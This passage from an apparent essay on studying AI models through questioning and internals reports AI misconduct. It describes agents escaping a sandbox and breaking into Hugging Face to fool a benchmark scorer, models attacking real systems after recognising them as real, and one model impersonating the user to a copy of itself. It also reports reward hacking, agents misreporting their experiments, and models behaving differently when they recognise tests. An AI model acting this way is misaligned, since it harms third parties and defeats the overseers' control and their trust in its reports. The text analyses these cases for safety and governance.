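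In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts, and the investigator read all the outputs. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The helper worked best on targets trained on documents. The investigator identified the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of attempts on those targets when it used plain-text continuations.

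Tools for reading activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on targets that had been trained on documents and given the milder training against confessions, and made almost no difference on comparable targets trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the investigator then failed to use. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, or couldn't tell signal from noise. The results therefore depend partly on Haiku 4.5's skill as an investigator, and people with more time might learn more from the same activations.

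On this evidence, a laboratory that examined only a model's internals would give up its most productive tools, which don't depend much on the model's honesty. When a model continues plain text or writes the user's next message, it isn't answering a question about itself, so training it to give evasive answers may not affect what it writes. The investigators learned more from text the model produced outside its usual role than from asking it what it was hiding.

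The 58 per cent success rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because the investigator was counted as successful even if only one of its ten guesses was correct. It might not have known which guess to believe. The researchers could score the guesses only because they had planted the behaviours, and nobody would already know the right answer for a model that acquired its behaviour by accident.

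### How answers shape an investigation

A researcher who sends a model a fixed list of ten questions has decided in advance what evidence to collect. If the researcher instead chooses each question after the first from four possible follow-ups, depending on the last answer, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible interviews, and the model's answers largely determine which one takes place. Conversation is useful because the researcher can pursue something that nobody anticipated, but it also gives the model some control over where the researcher looks. For example, an investigator that uses 20,000 of its 25,000 tokens on a harmless habit that the model mentioned unprompted has 5,000 left for anything else.

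Unlike a police interviewer, a researcher can rewind the conversation to an earlier point or start again with a model that remembers nothing. The researcher can then draw on what the model said in earlier conversations, which the model itself can't access. Agentic interpretability gives up some of this advantage by letting the model learn about its questioner.

The model's account of itself may be wrong without being deceptive. Kim and colleagues point out that native speakers can speak fluently without being able to teach the grammar rules they follow. Similarly, a model may handle very long documents badly but never mention it because it lacks that information about itself.

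What a model says may also contradict what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute put Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through simulated versions of a cybersecurity test. The model frequently launched attacks in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An interviewer relying on that answer would have expected it not to attack.

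False accounts can be persuasive, too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming test runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions led peralice to think the grader was wrong. After looking more closely at the code, peralice found that it used different numbers from the ones the model had described, and that the difference mattered.

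Denials deserve especially little weight. Suppose that one model in ten has some hidden behaviour, that 95 per cent of those models deny it, and that every model without one truthfully says so. After a denial, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 0.095.

The denial has reduced the chance from 10 to 9.5 per cent. Asking again more politely won't help much, because a model trained to deny something will probably deny it again.

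### Models that question other models

Companies now use models to question other models on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Before the release, it ran about 4,100 investigation sessions on the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an investigator model conducted every session, starting from a list of about 2,100 scenarios, mostly written by hand. A session could include dozens of separate conversations. The investigator could play the user, invent tools and their results, supply the opening words of a reply, or give the model real tools on an isolated computer. A separate judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method for an earlier model, reports 2,300 sessions and about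 1,150 scenarios, so the audit has nearly doubled in size.

People could not read all of this closely. At ten conversations per session and five minutes each, one person would need about 3,400 hours.

Even 4,100 sessions may miss a rare behaviour. If a model does something in one session in 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 4 per cent. At the same rate, a product that handles ten million conversations a day would produce it about a hundred times daily. The investigator improves the odds by trying to provoke bad behaviour, but only if someone has thought of the right kind of provocation. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations, and considers this an inherent limit of behavioural tests.

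Anthropic relies on the investigator to choose the questions and on the judge to interpret the answers, and the results contribute to a decision about releasing a product. Under Charnock and colleagues' narrower definition, the investigator and judge count as internally deployed, but the target they examine does not. Automating an audit may therefore reduce the number of people who read the target's text while increasing the number of models in use.

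The investigator also has to read whatever the target writes, and a person may see only the investigator's conclusions. If the target misleads the investigator, the error can reach the final report without any person having read the misleading text. Anthropic found a related example while monitoring its internal traffic. Fable 5.1 had asked a second copy of the model to post a code review, and the copy refused because the request hadn't come from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another copy with a message that claimed to be from the user and asked it not to seek confirmation again. A safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found such attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions, all aimed at finishing the user's task. But the episode shows that one model may mislead another about who is speaking, and an audit conducted by models has to guard against this.

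An investigator can also make mistakes on its own. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that AI agents can already do interpretability research when asked, and that the harder problem is now checking their work. Some agents claimed to have removed part of a network to test its role, but their code showed no such removal. Tan and two collaborators are building another agent to review this kind of research. It checks whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the findings, and whether the findings hold in new cases. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent.

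At some point a person has to check something directly, and reading a random sample of transcripts in full would be a modest start. If the investigator misreported one session in ten, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one misreported session, though the reader would still have to notice the error.

### What happens when a model recognises a test

A longer artificial conversation gives the model more clues that it is being tested. If each message had a 5 per cent chance of revealing the test, the chance of getting through 20 messages undetected would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

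Anthropic's latest figures suggest that models often recognise tests, and that this is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the audit transcripts, and a judge scored the evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The evidence passed the threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. These percentages exclude cases where a model recognised a test but nothing linked that to its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

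cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Both matter a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, a the rate of bad behaviour when it does and b the rate when it doesn't. The audit measures

r × a + (1 − r) × b,

whereas the rate in real use should be close to b, if the model rarely mistakes real use for a test. That seems a fair assumption, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of test recognition in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

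peralice provides some rough numbers to put into the formula. In one test environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. Setting a = 0.07, b = 0.34 and r = 0.43 gives a measured rate of about 22 per cent, although the model would cheat 34 per cent of the time in use. If it recognised 90 per cent of tests, the measured rate would be under 10 per cent.

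In the reverse case, the model behaves worse when it recognises a test, with a = 0.34 and b = 0.07. The measured rate is about 19 per cent, but the rate in use is 7 per cent. The two audits give almost the same result, although one model is nearly five times as likely as the other to cheat a customer.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model took fewer covert actions because it was reasoning about being evaluated, as Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2026 that recognising an artificial scenario did not reliably make Gemini behave better, and that Gemini took more unethical actions if it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a hacking contest. Recognition can also spoil a test of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports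 cases in which the model identified a web-search test and decrypted its answers.

Anthropic advises using its audit scores mainly to compare models, since the absolute numbers depend on the choice of scenarios. But comparisons can also mislead if one model recognises tests more often than another. With peralice's two rates, a model that recognised 32 per cent of tests would score about 25 per cent for bad behaviour, and one that recognised 43 per cent would score about 22 per cent. The second model would appear to be an improvement even if customers would see no difference between them.

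If a model recognises a test but behaves no differently, the inference still holds. The line that peralice added barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it, so an audit in that environment would have given a fairly accurate picture of the model. peralice calls the results very tentative, and telling a model that it is being tested is different from the model working that out itself. Still, running the same scenario with and without such a cue measures the quantity that cheema says is missing, and a laboratory could do this across a whole audit.

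Another option is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Some of Anthropic's test sessions begin with a real session from the company's internal use, and some include copies of its code. This brings the test closer to the situation the researchers want to predict, but it also gives the model real company material, which an invented scenario would not.

### Questioning a model and consulting an oracle

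Researchers who question a model want answers, as people who use it as an oracle do, but the two groups may differ in what they do with those answers. Suppose, adapting an example from Kim and colleagues' paper, that three people ask a model what makes an essay good, and it tells each of them that it likes flowery language. A student rewrites an essay to be more flowery. A linguist records the answer as an example of how models describe their tastes. A researcher uses the answer to predict how the model will grade 100 new essays, then has it grade them and counts the correct predictions.

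The student has used the model as an oracle. The linguist hasn't, because a false answer would be just as useful as a specimen. The researcher started with the model's answer but relies on the count.

The three readers had different purposes, but purpose alone can't separate study from oracle use. The model did the same computation each time, and each reader saw the same sentence. Researchers also don't always share the linguist's purpose. Kim and colleagues want models to teach people things no human knows. A chess player who asks a model for a new idea and then plays it relies on the answer as much as any customer.

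Scepticism makes more of a difference, though it's hard to sustain. peralice was looking for cheating and still nearly sided with the model against the grader. A careful reader can also be sceptical about each answer yet choose the next question based on those answers, so the model still influences the investigation.

Independent checks are a better defence, but what a check must be independent of depends on the claim it tests. The researcher's 100 essays can show that the model described its own grading correctly, but not that flowery essays are good, because the same model did the grading. To check a lesson about chess, Kim and colleagues suggest seeing whether the player's rating improves. Unlike the grandmasters' puzzles, games against other people would provide evidence that the model had no part in.

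Kim and colleagues propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter a model's internals while talking to it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. If the researchers suppress the features for Texas and ask the model what has changed, they know the right answer because they made the change. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with interventions it can't control. A model's account of its own motives is harder to check this way. The model might describe the researchers' changes accurately and still give a false account of a motive it acquired in training, and the researchers have no record of that motive to check the account against.

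## Test runs of unreleased models that reached other companies' systems in 2026

In some of Anthropic's audit sessions, the model had real tools on an isolated computer. OpenAI used a similar setup in July 2026, only to measure how well its models could attack software. The isolation failed, and the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### What OpenAI was measuring

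The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one gives a model software with a particular vulnerability, which the model must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran its models as agents and gave each one a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it could run commands. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internet-connected service on OpenAI's own network.

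About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and powered the other 5 per cent. The accompanying technical report adds that only a few staff used the research model, and that OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration between agents.

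OpenAI's products include filters that block dangerous hacking requests, but OpenAI switched these off for the test because they would have hidden what the models could do. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks, but a filter stops nine attempts in ten. The model would solve only about eight in the test, and OpenAI might then release it with far weaker protection than it needs.

That argument applies to filters but not to monitors. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that could read models' written reasoning and alert staff without changing the scores, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

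### From notes to an intrusion

The trouble began in training in May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the software service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. These missed signals are the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

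On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the notes, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found new ways to reach the internet and leave notes.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials publicly visible online and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get further into the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 production workers, the units that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

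Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began its own investigation on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its network. On 20 July, staff linked this activity to the intrusion, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. OpenAI's announcement (2026) called the stronger model "pre-release". An update a week later described it as a prototype for internal research only. The full account followed on 26 August.

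### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

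Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly for clues about how to fool this check, rather than for the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so several days of hacking could not have raised their scores.

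Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. OpenAI's models had never before given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If they are right, models must have reached the flag some other way in at least 70 of the tasks that OpenAI had recorded as solved, and the test may have been counting shortcuts as successes for some time.

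Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and often that it was wrong. Some refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been using the notes for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, if only briefly. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission.

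The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined and could redact their report. Their conclusions about what the agents did seem solid, since they could compare transcripts with messages. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

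### Misconfigured tests and models that went too far

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Irregular, a security company, had built these tests. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

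The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. It had reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be unacceptable, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026.
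- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

In a later assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests from the same supplier. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had also attacked a real website in an Irregular test with the same fault.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the test wasn't misconfigured. The agents could use the internet to download tools, but they were supposed to attack only a simulated network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents went beyond this in 10 of 122 runs. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6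 Sol. In one of those two, Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

The OpenAI incident is the clearest case of models exceeding their instructions, because they had to break through a barrier to leave the sandbox and many of them recognised that they were out of bounds. Even in that case, the prompt didn't explain what agents could do on the internet, although it listed the networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't.

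### The five questions, put to the July test

The table compares OpenAI's test with the simplest kind of internal study, in which researchers run a model on fixed text and save the activations.

| Question | ExploitGym agents | Forward pass with saved activations |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input? | OpenAI chose the tasks, but agents also read web pages and one another's notes | The researcher, in advance |
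| What leaves the machine? | Commands | Lists of numbers |
| Who or what receives it? | Programs that carried out the commands, other agents and Hugging Face's servers | A disk, then an analysis program |
| Does anyone rely on it? | OpenAI, to measure hacking ability | Researchers, for what they hope to learn |
| Do results return to the model? | Yes, after each command and through the notes | Only if the researcher starts another run |

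How much anyone relies on a model is a poor guide to the harm it can do. OpenAI relied on these models less than a customer relies on a chatbot, but a chatbot without tools could not have done the same damage. The loop in the last row also involved a model that was not in the original runs. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found credentials that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's network and used them to regain administrator access.

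### Running a model and running an agent

Researchers could run a complete transcript of one of the July agents through the same model as fixed text. Apart from rounding differences, the model would compute the same activations as it did during the attack, including those that led to each command. But the commands would only be part of the input, and no program would carry them out. Researchers could therefore study the moment when an agent decided to break into Hugging Face without any risk of another break-in.

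Running a model is different from running an agent with tools. Another break-in would be possible only if the researchers let the model continue the transcript and connected a program to carry out its commands. Anthropic is studying its own incidents by examining the models' internal states and by rerunning the incidents under altered conditions.

The agents' tools could do harm outside the sandbox only through a network connection. Anthropic's agents already had one, while OpenAI's had to create one by attacking the software service. Saved activations may also sit on a networked computer, but nothing there runs them as commands. In theory, they could trigger a flaw in the software that analyses them, but the model would have to produce the right numbers in a single pass, probably for a program it knew nothing about, whereas the July agents could try something, read the error message and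 try again.

Long runs gave the agents time to find and use the notes, which a single forward pass would not. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to do so the more they reasoned, and some ran for days. The agent that started the main exchange found a way to leave notes seven hours before using it to ask for help.

The number of agents also mattered, because rare successes become likely when many agents try. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, only about 6 per cent used the notes. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Once one had succeeded, it could tell the others. An activation patching experiment may take 400,000 forward passes, but no pass can store information for the next one to use.

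ExploitGym only measured the models, so any influence from rewards came from earlier training. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found agents earning rewards by getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. One agent, whose task was to reproduce the behaviour of a hidden program, broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common over the course of at least one training run.

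Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports experimental evidence that training on flawed tasks can cause such behaviour. A model trained on 80 tasks that all allowed cheating broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated companies. It behaved much worse than it had before this training. Another model generated the results of all its commands, so the experiment measured what the trained model would try to do, not whether it would succeed.

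Recording a model's activations involves no reward, but taking away its tools doesn't undo its training, as with the warehouse model. Someone who used OpenAI's research model as a microscope would be studying a model with a strong tendency to get around obstacles but no means of acting on that tendency.

OpenAI's usual safeguards would have helped a great deal. In a test after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. But a hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and only one had to find the credentials and share them. Safeguards that make a bad action rarer protect less when thousands of agents can benefit from a single success.

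### Whether release is still the barrier that matters

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, responded to the breach by writing that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." As quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), he expects a smart, misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal tests. Hobbhahn co-authored the 2025 warning by Stix and colleagues that companies would first deploy their most advanced systems internally. He now places the danger even earlier, before the model is put to use at all.

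If Hobbhahn is right, a promise not to release a microscope AI provides little safety. The agents' behaviour in May suggests that training one by reinforcement learning with tools could cause an incident before any researcher looked inside it. But every model in these incidents was running as an agent, and training a model to predict text doesn't require giving it a sandbox or executing what it writes. The incidents support Hobbhahn's view about agents, but they are much weaker evidence about the kind of predictor that Olah and Hubinger had in mind.

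The blogger Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, treats the breach as a failure of internal deployment and wants outside auditors and compulsory logs for untested models. Under Charnock and colleagues' narrower definition, the research model was only a test subject and wasn't deployed. Linch's remedies would make sense under either definition. Logs would be particularly useful for a model used as a microscope, because they could show whether researchers had only run forward passes or had also begun sampling outputs and connecting the model to tools.

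Another view is that the tests were badly designed. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since Claude had been following a prompt that contained false information. Anthropic now advises testers to check that every task is solvable, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The latter statement becomes false if someone misconfigures the machine, and a model relying on it may mistake real websites for part of the exercise.

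On this view, a careful laboratory could study almost any model safely. But the laboratories that made these mistakes are among the most experienced in the world, and they would probably also build the first powerful microscopes. They would have less to get wrong if they only ran forward passes and recorded the activations. If someone forgot to disconnect the machine from the internet, the model would still have no way to use the connection.

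Faulty design doesn't fully explain these incidents, either. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents knew they were out of bounds and continued, and OpenAI itself describes their actions as misaligned. By the end of August, Anthropic still blamed poor operational security but had added that its models explained away evidence and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* also treats the attack on Hugging Face as a demonstration of misalignment.

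This makes it unwise to rely on a model to stay within the limits of a study, even if it understands them. Microscope AI doesn't depend on the model's compliance, provided the model has no means to act. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes help, but that it's hard to build a secure one for something much smarter than its builders. Running a forward pass avoids part of this problem because the model can't probe the sandbox for weaknesses.

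Researchers who want to search a model's activations will probably still use AI agents with tools, because of the volume of data. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read, and activations take up far more space. A transcript of five million tokens would produce about 655 billion activations in a model with 131,072 per token. The laboratory would need to contain the agents searching them, even though the model under study would only run forward passes.

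### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. It encrypted the weights and moved them to restricted storage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI paused only some aspects of training. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

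Because an agent may defeat any single barrier, the new rules for research runs require high-risk code to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls. The riskiest runs are barred from even indirect internet access, except through a service that provides stored copies of pages for specific needs. OpenAI is also testing its unreleased models, including those it uses only internally or to train other models, for misaligned behaviour.

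OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. For models in the stronger Astra class, the rule covers every run with tools. Staff get the most serious alerts at any hour and must pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

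OpenAI is also changing its training. More of its graders now assess how a model completed a task, and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This addresses the 198 unsolved tasks more directly than a stronger sandbox does, because an agent that can give up has less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox.

The monitoring rule applies to runs with tools, so it doesn't cover a forward pass that only records activations. Such a pass also produces no written reasoning to monitor.

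## Where laws and company rules draw the line

OpenAI's new monitoring rule depends on whether a model has tools. The laws that cover large AI developers depend mostly on who gets access to a model, and sometimes on why they want it. These laws don't mention probing or activations in their definitions of deployment, so we have to judge whether a study counts using definitions that legislators wrote mainly with products in mind.

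### What California means by "deploy"

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Many of the models in published interpretability research are far smaller, and the law doesn't apply to them however they are used.

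Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. An employee isn't a third party, so nothing a company's own staff do with a model counts as deployment, whether they patch its activations or have it write all the company's code. The exclusion therefore matters only for outsiders, such as a testing organisation that receives the model before its release.

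The exclusion might not cover microscope AI when a third party does the work. Goodfire studied the DNA model Pleiades to learn about Alzheimer's disease, not to evaluate the model. Pleiades is far too small for SB 53 to cover, but a developer could give Goodfire an unreleased frontier model for the same purpose. Read literally, SB 53 would treat that as deployment, even if Goodfire looked only at activations, because Goodfire would be a third party whose primary purpose was neither to develop nor to evaluate the model. The same work by the developer's own staff would not be deployment.

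Under SB 53, a developer that deploys a frontier model must publish a transparency report on it, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers study and internal use, because it includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. "Storage" covers even weights that nobody runs, which makes sense because someone could steal them.

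Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The framework must explain how the company keeps unreleased weights secure and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The company also sends the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

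The word "extensively" appears only in the duty to review assessments before a decision. The duty to manage risks from internal use applies to any amount of use, and an employee who probes an unreleased model is using it internally in the ordinary sense of the words. But that duty covers only catastrophic risks, so a company could reasonably give recorded forward passes a single line in its framework.

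### New York, Illinois and a vetoed bill

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. The exemption would help a university that trained a frontier model, since several universities in New York have revenues well above $500 million. But it does little for a professor who probes a company's model, because the duties fall on the developer anyway.

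New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The act doesn't define "operate", but a researcher who runs forward passes on a computer in Manhattan is operating the model in the ordinary sense. Running a model purely for study can therefore trigger a legal duty. The duty is light, because the statement names the company, its main owners and some contacts but doesn't have to list its models. A developer that already sells a frontier model in New York will have filed one.

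Illinois has a similar filing duty from January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies annual independent audits as the main difference from the other two states. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both start in 2028. A smaller difference matters more for the study of models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* excludes access for "researching, developing, or evaluating" a model, while California and New York exclude access only for developing or evaluating one.

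The extra word should protect outside academics who want to understand how a model works without testing it for anything in particular. It might not protect Goodfire in the imaginary case, because someone who searches a model's activations for signs of Alzheimer's disease is researching the model but also using it to research the disease. Microscope AI always does both, so a developer would have to argue about which purpose was primary.

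The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which nearly became law, would have drawn a different line. Before using a model for "a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or to compliance with the law, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm (such as mass casualties), keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have barred the developer from using the model for that purpose.

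This clause didn't require a third party, so it would have applied when an employee used an unreleased model to write ordinary company code or to study a disease. "Exclusively" is also stricter than "primary", so a test that was also meant to produce useful software would probably have fallen outside the protection for evaluation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes him objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to the bill's rule about use in that passage.

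### Europe's two research exemptions

The European Union's AI Act treats models and systems separately. It applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the market, and to companies that place an AI system on the market or put one into service. A company can put a system into service without having any customers, because the term includes supplying a system "for own use".

Two provisions exempt research:

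- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, and their output, if the developer built them specifically for scientific research and development and puts them into service for nothing else.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act could exempt a model for its whole life, provided that it is only ever used for scientific research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives as examples models built for interpretability research and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. A general-purpose model that a company intends to sell doesn't qualify, because science isn't its only purpose. Article 2(8) still exempts research on such a model until the company puts it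 to use.

Recital 97 makes the end of that period harder to identify. (Recitals are introductory passages that help people interpret an EU law's articles but can't override them.) Under the recital, the obligations for a general-purpose model start when the model reaches the market. But a model also counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. The exception is a model used only in internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

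Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act can cover models a company uses only internally. A company that gives its staff an AI system supplies it for its own use, and so puts it into service. To do serious work, such as helping to design the next model, a general-purpose model needs tools and access to company data, so the company has to build it into a system. Under recital 97, the model then counts as being on the market, and its developer's obligations apply.

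Pistillo argues that the research exemptions don't change this result. A model that helps with coding, legal work and research doesn't have science as its only purpose, and recital 25 keeps other systems used for research within the Act. Article 2(8) arguably exempts only work done before internal deployment begins. Pistillo adds that it would be strange for the Act to cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable general-purpose models.

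The opposing reading relies on the Act's wording. The article on scope covers systems that are put into service, but it covers general-purpose models only if they are placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. And recital 97's exception for internal processes seems written for a company that uses its own model.

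That exception probably doesn't help much with programming. A company whose engineers rely on a model to write the code for its products would struggle to show that this work isn't essential to those products. The exception might more easily cover an internal research assistant. Pistillo regards the whole question as open, understandably, since recital 97 supports both sides.

The dispute matters less for a researcher's probing. Article 2(8) clearly exempts a script that exists only to test a model before anyone uses it, even if one could say that a script for recording activations integrates the model into a system, since every run involves some small system. If staff are already using the same model for other work, then on Pistillo's reading the Act already covers the model, and probing it doesn't change that.

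The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds some duties during development. Companies that sign it agree to assess the most serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release. They also agree to continue developing or using a model only if those risks are acceptable. But the code applies only to models that the Act covers. Kwon and Casper note that the code's detailed reports on individual models are due when a company places a model on the market. For a model that never leaves the company, regulators would mostly see a general description of the company's procedures.

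### Access, wide use and release

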